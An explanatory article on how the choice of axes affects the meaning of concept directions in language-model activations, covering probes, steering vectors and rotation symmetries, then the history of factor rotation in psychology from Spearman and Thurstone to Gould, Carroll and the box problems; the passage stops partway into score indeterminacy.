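# Basis choice and the meaning of directions in a model's activations

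## What are directions, bases and rotations in a model's activations?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In much of the work on language models, researchers find a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers that is related to a concept, such as honesty, refusal or the French language, and name the direction after that concept. This practice assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says roughly that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

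If a researcher is right that a direction "is" honesty, the link between the two should at least remain when someone else describes the same model with other axes, or uses another method to find a direction that fits the evidence equally well. This condition is stricter than it sounds, and most of the difficulties with it already appear in two dimensions.

### Activation vectors, probes and steering vectors

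A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers use these lists. Each layer takes weighted sums of the entries as its input and adds its output back to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that layers "read from" it and "write to" it.

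After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final activation vector λ into one score for each word in the vocabulary. Each word has an unembedding vector γ, and its score is the dot product λ · γ, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The model's probability for that word is proportional to exp(λ · γ).

Linear probes and steering vectors both connect directions with concepts. A linear probe detects a concept in a model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept, fits a logistic regression to tell them apart, and keeps the weights. The probe's score for a new activation is the dot product of that activation with the weights. A researcher adds a steering vector to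 the activations while the model runs to change the model's behaviour. The simplest steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it.

A claim that a direction represents a concept could rest on either tool, or on neither. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings:

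- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along the same line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can detect the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

One direction may not satisfy all three, and showing that it satisfies one doesn't show that it satisfies the others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, that a probe for refusal shows only that someone can decode refusal from a layer, and a successful steering vector shows only that it changes refusals under the tested conditions. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

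Whether a linear probe can find a concept also depends on how the concept is defined. In one early test on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues argue from cases like this that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Specifying all of these still doesn't determine which axes to use.

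### One vector, three sets of axes

In a model whose activation vectors have two entries, one vector might be (3, 1). The entries are coordinates, so the vector is 3 steps along the first axis, (1, 0), plus 1 step along the second, (0, 1). A basis is a set of axes in which every vector has exactly one list of coordinates.

If we now turn both axes by 45 degrees, the new axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps their length at 1. The same vector now has coordinates (2.83, −1.41). Its length is still √10, about 3.16, and its angle with any other vector is unchanged. A change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles the same is a rotation.

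Suppose someone named the first old axis "honesty" and the second "formality". The first new axis is an equal blend of the two. Someone who started from the new axes would have looked for a name for that blend, and might well have found one. Both pairs of axes reproduce every activation perfectly, so we can't use fit to the data to decide which pair of names is better. Psychologists argued about the same problem for decades in debates over factor rotation.

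A rotation plainly moves all the axes, but a vector's coordinate on one axis can also change when only another axis moves, which is easier to miss. If we keep the first axis, (1, 0), and replace the second with (1, 1)/√2, the axes are no longer perpendicular, but they still form a basis. The vector (3, 1) is now the sum of 1.41 steps along the slanted axis, which give (1, 1), and 2 steps along the first axis. Its coordinate on the first axis has dropped from 3 to 2.

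| Axes | Coordinates of the vector | Coordinate on (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 | (2.83, −1.41) | (1, 0) is not an axis | 3 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 1.41) | 2 | 3 |

So "how much honesty is in this activation?" has two answers. The dot product with the honesty direction measures the projection, which is how far the activation extends along that direction, regardless of the other axes. The coordinate measures how much of the honesty direction must be added to the other axes' contributions to produce the activation. Here the slanted axis supplies one of the projection's three units. In a basis of perpendicular unit axes the two numbers are equal, which is probably why people confuse them.

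Neither number is wrong, because a direction's coordinate depends on which other directions are in the list. When the concept directions aren't perpendicular, swapping one concept for another can change the amounts of all the remaining concepts, even though the model and the activation stay the same.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The coordinate 2 is the dot product of (3, 1) with (1, −1), not with the axis (1, 0). The weights used to compute the coordinate along this axis therefore point 45 degrees away from it.

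An example from brain imaging gives this a practical meaning. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (in print in *NeuroImage* from February 2014), considered two recording channels. The first picks up a signal of interest plus noise, say a heartbeat. The second picks up only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise.

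The best detector subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). For the activation (3, 1), the noise is 1 and the signal is 2. When the signal grows by one unit, the activation moves by (1, 0), since the second channel contains no signal. That channel's weight is still as large in magnitude as the first's, because subtracting that channel cancels the noise.

From here on, the signal's reading direction is (1, −1), the weights that best detect it, and its writing direction is (1, 0), along which the activation changes when the signal changes. Haufe and colleagues call these the filter and the pattern. The size of a reading weight is a bad guide to where the signal is. In their second example, the averages of two classes differ only in the first channel, but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), again because of correlated noise. The weighted combination correlates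 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Their general result converts one kind of direction into the other. For a single detector with weights w, the writing direction is

a = Σw / Var(w · x),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together. In the two-channel case, with signal and noise uncorrelated, multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (Var(signal), 0), and dividing by the variance of the detector's output leaves exactly (1, 0). For several detectors at once the formula is A = ΣWS⁻¹, where the columns of W are the detectors and S is the covariance matrix of their outputs. Reading and writing directions coincide if the channels are uncorrelated and vary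 equally, which is rarely the case in brain data and no safer an assumption for a language model.

Haufe and colleagues note that their formula shows where a given detector's output appears in the data, but not whether the detector has isolated the right thing. In Park and colleagues' example for language models, a probe for French can use gender as evidence if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, and its weights will then partly reflect gender.

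In image classifiers, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that classifier weights pick up distractor signals and point away from the concept's own direction, and proposed pattern-based vectors instead. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) made a direct comparison in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It built a continuous family of directions that starts at the mean difference and increasingly corrects it for the spread of activations within each class, much as (1, −1) corrects (1, 0) for the noise. It then used every direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, setting the steering strength so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

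Across the three models and both concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but that advantage shrank or vanished when probing and steering used matched texts. The experiment covers only one mathematical family of probes, and a probe trained in the ordinary way may lie outside it. Still, people commonly add a probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector, which assumes that the best probe direction is also the best steering direction, and that was mostly false in this experiment.

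### More directions than dimensions

A basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions. Interpretability researchers often want more, because a language model plausibly keeps track of far more concepts than its activation vectors have entries. Many neurons also have to share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of their output has to pass through it.

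A set with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete, and a vector's coordinates in it are not unique. Consider the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The vector (3, 1) is 3 of the first plus 1 of the second, but it is also 2 of the first plus √2 of the third. In general, the amounts 3 − t, 1 − t and t√2 add up to the same vector for any number t, so if each direction represents a concept, the vector alone doesn't determine the amount of the first concept.

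The dot products are still well defined (3, 1 and 2.83), but they can't serve as the amounts of each direction in the vector, because adding the three directions in those amounts gives a different vector, (5, 3).

To get a single answer, a researcher has to add a preference. A natural one is to use as few directions as possible, but t = 0, t = 1 and t = 3 tie because each uses two directions. Choosing the smallest total of absolute amounts breaks the tie in favour of t = 1. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, rely on similar preferences. The preference may be a good one, but it comes from the researcher's choice of objective, not from the activation.

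### Identifiability and three freedoms

The examples lack what statisticians call identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, up to changes named in advance. Some changes are harmless. For example, a steering vector and the same vector at twice the length differ only in how strongly one has to apply them, so it makes sense to count them as one direction. Joshi and colleagues put the idea in terms of an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can pick out as a group but can't narrow down any further.

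The class depends on which tests are available. For example, looking at or weighing two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. So a direction that can't be identified from one kind of evidence may be identifiable with another.

Three freedoms account for most of the trouble with directions.

1. Rotation.
2. Any invertible linear map.
3. The addition of null-space vectors.

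A researcher can apply a rotation, like the 45-degree turn from before, to a whole network by rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it so that the changes cancel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained transformer. Its test loss changed only slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The changes cancelled because the network's normalisation step, which rescales each vector before a layer uses it, gave the same result in any rotated axes. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes the same exact symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm, a common form of that step. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, although training might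 still favour some axes over others.

An invertible linear map is a linear change of coordinates that can be undone. It can stretch and slant the axes as well as turn them, as replacing one axis with (1, 1)/√2 did. Rotations are a special case. At the model's output, Park and colleagues multiply all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and the final activation vectors by the inverse of its transpose, A⁻ᵀ. The dot products between unembedding and activation vectors don't change, so every word probability stays exactly the same, but the angles between concept directions can change. Because training evaluates only the probabilities, it gives no basis for calling one set of angles correct.

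Under such a map, reading and writing directions transform differently. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state that if activations change by A, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. In the example with slanted axes, a displacement of one step along the first axis has the entries (1, 0) in both the old and new coordinates. A probe with the weights (1, 0) needs the weights (1, 0.71) in the new coordinates to keep giving the score 3. The displacement and the probe had the same entries in the old coordinates, but they are different kinds of object. A rotation changes both in the same way, because A⁻ᵀ equals A.

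The extent of this second freedom in a real transformer depends on the architecture. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that arbitrary invertible maps don't preserve standard LayerNorm, another common normalisation step, so the residual stream of a model that uses it has less freedom than the output formula suggests.

One can also object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about the model that exists. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such an angle belongs to that set of weights, and that anyone who attributes it to something more general has to show that it stays stable across training runs. Another response is to choose a geometry by a principle. Park and colleagues require an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that makes concepts perpendicular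 whenever they can vary independently. For example, the language of a word (English or French) can vary independently of the sex of the person it refers to, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. This requirement rules out most inner products, but still leaves as many numbers to choose as the space has dimensions. Park and colleagues fix those numbers by a convenient choice for which they say they have no principle.

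The third freedom is to change the vector while keeping the model and its axes fixed. A null space is the set of changes to an activation that leave a given output unchanged. Suppose that everything the toy model does later depends only on x₁ − x₂. Then adding any multiple of (1, 1) has no effect. For example, (3, 1) and (4, 2) both give 2. Adding the steering vector (1, 0) raises x₁ − x₂ by 1, but so does adding (2, 1) or (0, −1), even though (0, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 0). If someone calls (1, 0) the honesty vector because of its effect on the output, they could call the other two honesty vectors for the same reason.

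Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general form. Let J be the matrix of first-order effects, which lists how much each output score changes for a small change in each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output to first order, and if there is one such nonzero v₀, there are infinitely many. Their proof covers small steering strengths, where the first-order approximation is good. J differs from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ with no first-order effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Only a vector in the null space of J for every prompt has no first-order effect on any of them. The size of this shared null space in an actual language model has to be measured.

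## Why did psychologists disagree about whether rotated factors are real?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the others. He proposed that one general ability, which he called g, affects performance on every test, and that each test also depends on its own specific ability. His method grew into factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many tests.

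Factors can be rotated only when there are two or more. In an example from Revelle (2025), *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, six tests depend on one factor with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.4. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their weights, so the first two correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The only other weights on a single factor that give the same correlations are these weights with every sign flipped.

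Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, objected in *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931) that real sets of tests often contain group factors, which only some of the tests share, and that Spearman's method could handle these only indirectly. He therefore allowed several factors at once. This made it possible to rotate the factors, which led to several decades of argument.

### The factor model

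Let x be one person's scores on a set of tests, scaled so that each test has mean 0 and variance 1. The factor model is

x = Λf + ε.

Here f lists the person's values on the factors, and ε lists the part of each score that no other test shares, including measurement error. The matrix Λ has a row for each test and a column for each factor. Its entries, called loadings, are the weights of the factors in each test score. Each column of Λ is therefore the writing direction of one factor.

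The model assumes that the unique parts ε are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Φ holds the correlations between the factors and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the variances of the unique parts. Because each test has variance 1, Σ is also the table of correlations.

If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ is the identity matrix I and drops out of the formula. Now take any rotation T, which by definition satisfies TTᵀ = I, and replace the loadings Λ with ΛT and the factors f with Tᵀf. The scores don't change, since ΛTTᵀf = Λf, and neither do the correlations:

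(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

So every rotation fits exactly as well as the original. Testing more people gives a better estimate of Σ, but it doesn't help choose T.

### Four tests and two explanations

Suppose tests A and B are verbal and tests C and D are spatial. A and B load 0.8 on one factor and 0.2 on another, while C and D load 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The correlation between A and B is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the correlation between C and D is the same. The correlation between a verbal and a spatial test is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

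A single factor couldn't produce this table. If it did, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D would equal the correlation of A with C times that of B with D. Here the two products are 0.46 and 0.10.

Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings of A and B to (0.71, −0.42) and those of C and D to (0.71, 0.42). The correlations stay at 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 within each pair and 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 across pairs.

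A psychologist who saw only the original loadings would probably report two abilities, one mostly verbal and one mostly spatial. A psychologist who saw only the rotated loadings would probably report one general ability that helps equally on all four tests, plus a contrast between people better at spatial tests and people better at verbal ones. These are different theories of the mind, and the four tests give no reason to prefer either.

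Rotating factors from real measurements can also change their interpretation without changing how well they fit the data. Revelle analysed correlations among eight body measurements from 305 people. Before rotation, all eight loaded positively on one factor. On the other, weight and chest size had the opposite sign to height and limb length. These factors could be called overall size and stockiness. After rotation, height loaded 0.86 on the first factor and 0.30 on the second, while weight loaded 0.22 and 0.92, which suggests length and bulk. The typical error in the reproduced correlations was 0.02 both before and after rotation.

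### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone's solution was to look for axes that give many loadings of zero. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists the five rules of what Thurstone called simple structure, for a loading matrix with m factors:

1. Each test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests have a zero loading on one but not on the other.
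4. With four or more factors, every pair of factors has several tests that load on neither.
5. For every pair of factors, only a few tests load on both.

Thurstone had two main reasons for thinking that such axes provide information about causes. The first is that a task rarely needs every ability. Someone can presumably solve a spelling test without imagining how a solid object looks from behind. If abilities are separate causes, the true loadings contain zeros, and randomly placed axes would almost never show them. A few zeros prove nothing, because with m factors, anyone who lets the factors correlate can rotate the axes until each factor has m − 1 zeros. Thurstone required more zeros than that, so that finding them would be hard to explain by the choice of axes.

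Thurstone's other reason was stability. He hoped that a test would keep its loadings when a researcher moved it to another set of tests with the same common factors, as Gorsuch explains in *Basic Factor Models*. A general factor placed where it explains the most shared variance doesn't give tests such stable loadings. In the four-test example, that position gives every test a loading of 0.71. If a researcher adds two more verbal tests like A and B, the position moves towards the verbal tests. A's loading rises to about 0.80 and C's falls to about 0.56, although neither the two tests nor the people who took them have changed. The axes with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 can stay where they were, so A and C can keep their loadings on them.

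These arguments only work if each cause has no effect on some of the tests. Gorsuch calls the choice of simple structure mathematically arbitrary, and it can mislead. For example, if alertness affects every mental test, its column of true loadings has no zeros, and a researcher who looks for zeros will rotate away from the cause.

Thurstone rotated his axes by hand, which could take weeks. To automate the work, researchers needed a formula, but the rules weren't written as one. Revelle quotes the psychologist John Carroll, who wrote in 1953 that hardly any single mathematical expression could embody all the rules. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, became the most popular formula. It squares the loadings, takes the variance of the squares within each column, and picks the rotation with the largest sum of these variances. A column's variance is high when its factor has some large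 loadings and some near zero.

In the four-test example, each original column has two squared loadings of 0.64 and two of 0.04. Their mean is 0.34, each differs from it by 0.30, and the variance is 0.09. After the 45-degree rotation, all four squares in a column are equal, so the variance is 0. At an angle θ from the original axes, the variance is 0.09 cos²(2θ). This is largest at the original axes, so varimax selects the original loadings of 0.8 and 0.2.

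It would be a mistake to count this as evidence against a general ability. According to Revelle, Kaiser designed varimax precisely because an earlier criterion tended to produce a general factor. A method built to avoid general factors will usually report that there isn't one. (When the factors aren't Gaussian, varimax can also work as a statistical inference about them, but the correlations alone don't support that use.)

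### Correlated factors and the return of the general factor

Thurstone also doubted that abilities are uncorrelated. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, so the axes need not be perpendicular. Strictly speaking, it is an invertible linear map that keeps each factor's variance at 1, not a rotation.

For the four tests, one factor can now point directly at A and B and the other at C and D. The loadings become (0.82, 0) for A and B and (0, 0.82) for C and D, with a correlation of 0.47 between the factors. Each factor has two exact zeros, the number Thurstone's second rule requires. The correlation between a test in one pair and a test in the other is still 0.82 × 0.47 × 0.82 = 0.32, but in this model it comes entirely from the correlation between the factors.

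With oblique factors, a test's coordinate on a factor again differs from its projection onto that factor. Revelle distinguishes the pattern matrix, which contains the loadings, from the structure matrix, which contains the correlations between tests and factors. Whether test A is related to spatial ability depends on which matrix one uses. Its loading on the spatial factor is 0, but its correlation with that factor is 0.39, because people with high verbal ability tend to have high spatial ability in this model.

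If factors correlate, a researcher can run a factor analysis on them to find second-order factors, which explain the correlations between other factors. With only two correlated factors, the researcher has to assume that both depend equally on the second-order factor, which gives each a loading of √0.47, or 0.69. Each test then has a loading of 0.82 × 0.69 = 0.57 on this general factor, and 0.60 on the part of its own factor that the general factor doesn't explain. So a general ability that Thurstone's rotation seemed to have removed reappears as a second-order factor.

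| Explanation | Loadings of A and B | Loadings of C and D | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent abilities | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0 |
| General ability and a contrast | 0.71, −0.42 | 0.71, 0.42 | 0 |
| Two correlated abilities | 0.82, 0 | 0, 0.82 | 0.47 |
| General ability and two group abilities | 0.57, 0.60, 0 | 0.57, 0, 0.60 | 0 |

All four rows give the same correlations, but they differ in how much of a test's variance the general ability accounts for. The share is 0.71², or 50%, in the row with a contrast and 32% in the last row.

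Revelle demonstrates the procedure on nine of Thurstone's tests, which include vocabulary, word fluency and reasoning tasks. The analysis produces three oblique factors with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59. A second-order general factor explains these correlations, and the three factors load on it at 0.7 to 0.8. The nine tests load on the general factor at between 0.54 and 0.73. Thurstone came to accept that a second-order general factor might correspond to Spearman's g.

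### The dispute over general intelligence

By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists agreed on most of the algebra but still disagreed about which loadings to publish and what those loadings described.

Spearman thought of g as something like a mental energy that a person can direct at any task. His best evidence was that tests of very different content correlate positively. Cyril Burt, who succeeded him at University College London, also extracted a general factor first, then described what remained with group factors and contrasts. This is the obvious order if the aim is to explain as much as possible with one number. Given that aim, Thurstone's rotation seems to spread a common element over several factors until it is hard to see.

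Thurstone answered with the argument from zeros and stability. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1935), he described scientific constructs, including those of physics, as human inventions for understanding nature. He still thought that some constructs track causes better than others, and that simple structure is a way to find the better ones.

One can also regard the axes as a convention. Burt wrote at times that factors are convenient abstractions, not concrete things in the head, although his critics doubt that he kept to this view. Longitude has to be measured from some line, and the choice of Greenwich is a convention, whereas the Earth's spin determines the equator. Psychologists disagree about whether the position of g is like Greenwich or like the equator. Correlations between tests can't settle this, just as a list of distances between cities wouldn't reveal how the Earth spins.

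In 1981 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the argument to a wide public in *The Mismeasure of Man*, a book against ranking people and groups by "measuring intelligence as a single quantity" (quoted in Schools Wikipedia, *The Mismeasure of Man*, 2007). Gould accused Spearman and Burt of reification, which means treating the product of a mathematical summary as a real thing.

The first objection is that the same tests support a dominant general factor, g, on one set of axes and several abilities without a dominant factor on a rotated set, so the mathematics can't show that g exists. The second objection, which would apply even if there were only one possible set of axes, is that a component can summarise correlated measurements without representing a single cause. Gould imagined collecting his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of a pet turtle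 and the average distance between galaxies over ten years. All of these go up, so they correlate strongly and one component would summarise them very well, but no single cause explains them.

In a retrospective review, *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, Carroll (1995) replied that Gould had misunderstood what factor analysis is for. Carroll had worked on rotation formulas in the 1950s and had spent years reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). He let the factors correlate and found a hierarchy with many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and a general factor at the top. Gould's main target was the axis that explains the most variance. Carroll's general factor isn't simply that axis, and a rotation to simple structure doesn't get rid of it.

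Gould was right that a large general factor on unrotated axes is weak evidence for a general ability, because rotation can replace it with the two-ability loadings, which fit the scores equally well. But Carroll was also right that rotation can't remove the general element entirely. In the four-test example, the verbal and spatial tests correlate at 0.32 however the axes are rotated, so every row of the table must reproduce that correlation, through a general factor, correlated factors or small loadings of 0.2.

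But a positive correlation doesn't need a single cause either. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, proposed that each test draws on a random sample of a very large number of small, independent mental elements. If every test used 32% of them, any two tests would overlap by chance and have an expected correlation of 0.32, although no element affected all the tests. A factor analysis of the scores would still produce a general factor. So the hierarchy is an answer to the argument about rotation but not to Gould's second argument.

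*Factor Analysis* (2004), a reference article, makes a more general case for realism by contrasting factors with principal components, which are weighted sums of the observed variables chosen to explain as much of their variance as possible. Components change when the set of variables changes, so they have no existence apart from that set. A common factor isn't a sum of the variables, and it can, but need not, correspond to something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Finding out how often rotation identifies such things requires data whose causes are already known.

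### Thurstone's box problem

In ordinary research on abilities, nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* notes that this leaves researchers to judge results subjectively. It lists three studies that avoided the problem by using physical objects (boxes, balls and cups of coffee), but points out that each was only a single demonstration.

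Thurstone's boxes are the best-known example. He invented 20 boxes, each with a length, width and height, and calculated 20 quantities from these, such as the square or logarithm of one side or the perimeter of a face. He analysed only the correlations among the 20 quantities. This produced three factors, and at first none matched a dimension of the boxes. After rotation to simple structure, they were easy to recognise as length, width and height.

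For his 1947 textbook, Thurstone made a second version with 30 boxes and 26 quantities. *ThurstoneBox26* (2024), from the documentation for the statistics package fungible, quotes Thurstone as saying that his laboratory measured these boxes, but Browne calls them hypothetical. Thurstone never published the raw measurements, but he published the correlations, and people have tested rotation methods on those correlations ever since.

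Browne's reanalysis makes the result look both better and worse. One formula, geomin, closely follows Thurstone's first rule by favoring solutions in which each test has at least one loading near zero. With oblique factors, it came very close to Thurstone's solution by hand, and the loadings fit the known dimensions of the boxes. Height loaded 0.99 on one factor and almost nothing on the other two. Height times length loaded 0.64 on each of two factors and −0.01 on width. The product of all three sides loaded between 0.45 and 0.48 on all three factors.

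Varimax and direct quartimin, a standard method for oblique rotation, both failed on the same correlations. Browne argues that they failed because they look for clusters in which each quantity depends on a single factor. Only 3 of the 26 quantities depend on a single factor, and 21 depend on two.

The successful formulas had another problem. They can have several local optima, meaning rotations that no small turn improves, so the answer depends on where the computer starts. Browne ran each method from 100 random starting points:

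| Method, without reweighting of tests | Starts that recovered the dimensions | Was the best-scoring solution the right one? |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax (perpendicular factors) | 0 of 100 | No |
| Direct quartimin (oblique) | 0 of 100 | No |
| Infomax (oblique) | 12 of 100 | No |
| Geomin (perpendicular) | 27 of 100 | No |
| Geomin (oblique) | 16 of 100 | Yes |

In most cases, then, the right solution was in the list but didn't have the best score. Browne concluded that no one could choose it without knowing how Thurstone had produced the data. Thurstone had that knowledge and could use it at every step when he rotated by hand.

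Cureton and Mulaik had proposed giving more weight to tests that probably depend on one factor, and with their weights every method Browne tried recovered the boxes' dimensions. He then constructed a case where the weights made the result worse. Ten tests each depended on exactly one of three uncorrelated factors, and two more had loadings of 0.1 on two factors. The scheme gave the ten clear tests no weight, so the two weak ones determined the position of the axes. Four tests that should have loaded 0.9 on one factor and 0 on the others loaded 0.52 on all three. Varimax without the weights recovered the correct loadings.

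So no formula in Browne's comparison works for every kind of data. Each works when its assumption about the loadings is correct. A method with a different assumption can give yet another answer, as Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005) reported for these same boxes in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*.

### Armstrong's metal boxes

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, used boxes to argue the opposite of Thurstone's view. In his fictional example, Tom Swift works for a metals company and receives 63 solid metal boxes, seven of each of nine metals. Swift knows some factor analysis but no geometry or metallurgy. His staff measure 11 properties of each box: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. Five of these (thickness, width, length, density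 and cost per pound) determine the other six.

Swift uses principal components and keeps every component that explains more variance than a single measurement would. This leaves three, which explain 90.7% of the variance. He rotates them while keeping them perpendicular, and looks only at loadings above 0.70. Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length load on one factor, which he names "compactness" with some difficulty. Density and cost per pound load on another, which he names "intensity". Length, the diagonal and the cross-section have negative loadings on the remaining factor, so he calls it "shortness".

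None of the three names would help anyone understand boxes. Swift then adds nine more properties, including hardness and melting point, and gets five factors that explain almost 90% of the variance. He names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong concluded that a researcher without a theory has no way to evaluate the factors, however much variance they explain.

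Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Armstrong had shown what happens when someone uses factor analysis badly. The original data were gone, so they worked from a reconstructed table of correlations and first confirmed that Swift's choices led to almost the same three components. They then fitted common factors instead of components, kept four after comparing the size of each factor with what random data would produce, and let the factors correlate. The four factors were thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost.

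| | Thurstone (1947) | Armstrong | Preacher and MacCallum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 26 | 11 | 11 |
| Known causes | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Model | Common factors | Principal components | Common factors |
| Number kept | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rotation | Oblique, by hand | Perpendicular | Oblique, by computer |
| Causes recovered | All 3 | None clearly | 3, plus 2 merged into one |

The number of factors seems to have mattered most. Armstrong himself reports that when Swift keeps four components and changes nothing else, he gets factors that could be named thickness, width, length and intensity. Letting the factors correlate probably made the result cleaner. Armstrong's boxes had to be at least as wide as they were thick and at least as long as they were wide, so their dimensions couldn't be independent. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by similar rules, thickness and width correlated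 0.60. With four perpendicular components, width had stray loadings of 0.38 on thickness and 0.24 on length, and in the oblique solution these were 0.03 and −0.12. But Preacher and MacCallum also switched from components to common factors for the oblique solution, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the rotation.

A weaker form of Armstrong's objection still holds. He had already granted that the four-factor result looks reasonable "since we know the theory", but doubted that Swift would have preferred it. Statistical tests for the number of factors partly resolve this doubt. But when the tests disagree, Preacher and MacCallum recommend rotating different numbers of factors and judging which result is easiest to interpret. That would be hard for someone who knew nothing about boxes.

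No rotation separated density from cost. There were only nine metals, and gold is both the densest and the most expensive of them. Factor analysis tends to merge two causes that rise and fall together in the sample, even if they can vary separately, as they do in lead, which is dense but cheap. Armstrong makes a similar point about volume and surface area, which correlated 0.969. A very thin box can have the same surface area as a cube and much less volume, but Swift might conclude from the correlation that the two measure the same thing.

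Preacher and MacCallum succeeded with direct quartimin, a rotation that failed on Thurstone's boxes. The difference is probably due to the measurements. Five of Armstrong's 11 each depend on only one cause, compared with 3 of Thurstone's 26. A clean result from a rotation therefore reflects the choice of tests as well as the causes. Browne reports a suspicion that psychologists have come to select tests that depend on one factor partly because the available rotation methods only work well with such tests. If so, the agreement between methods on standard sets of ability tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

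### Score indeterminacy

Even if everyone agrees on the axes and the loadings are known exactly, each person's value on each factor is still not determined. This problem is separate from rotation, since it arises even for Spearman's single factor, which has nothing to rotate. The mathematician Edwin Wilson raised it against Spearman in 1928.

This happens because the model has more unknowns than equations. In the four-test example, each person has four scores but six unobserved quantities: two factor values and four unique parts. The description is therefore overcomplete, and many combinations of factor values and unique parts give the same four scores.

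The size of the problem depends on R², the share of a factor's variance that the best weighted sum of the tests can predict. (The weights of that sum are a reading direction.) Write the factor as

f = p + e,

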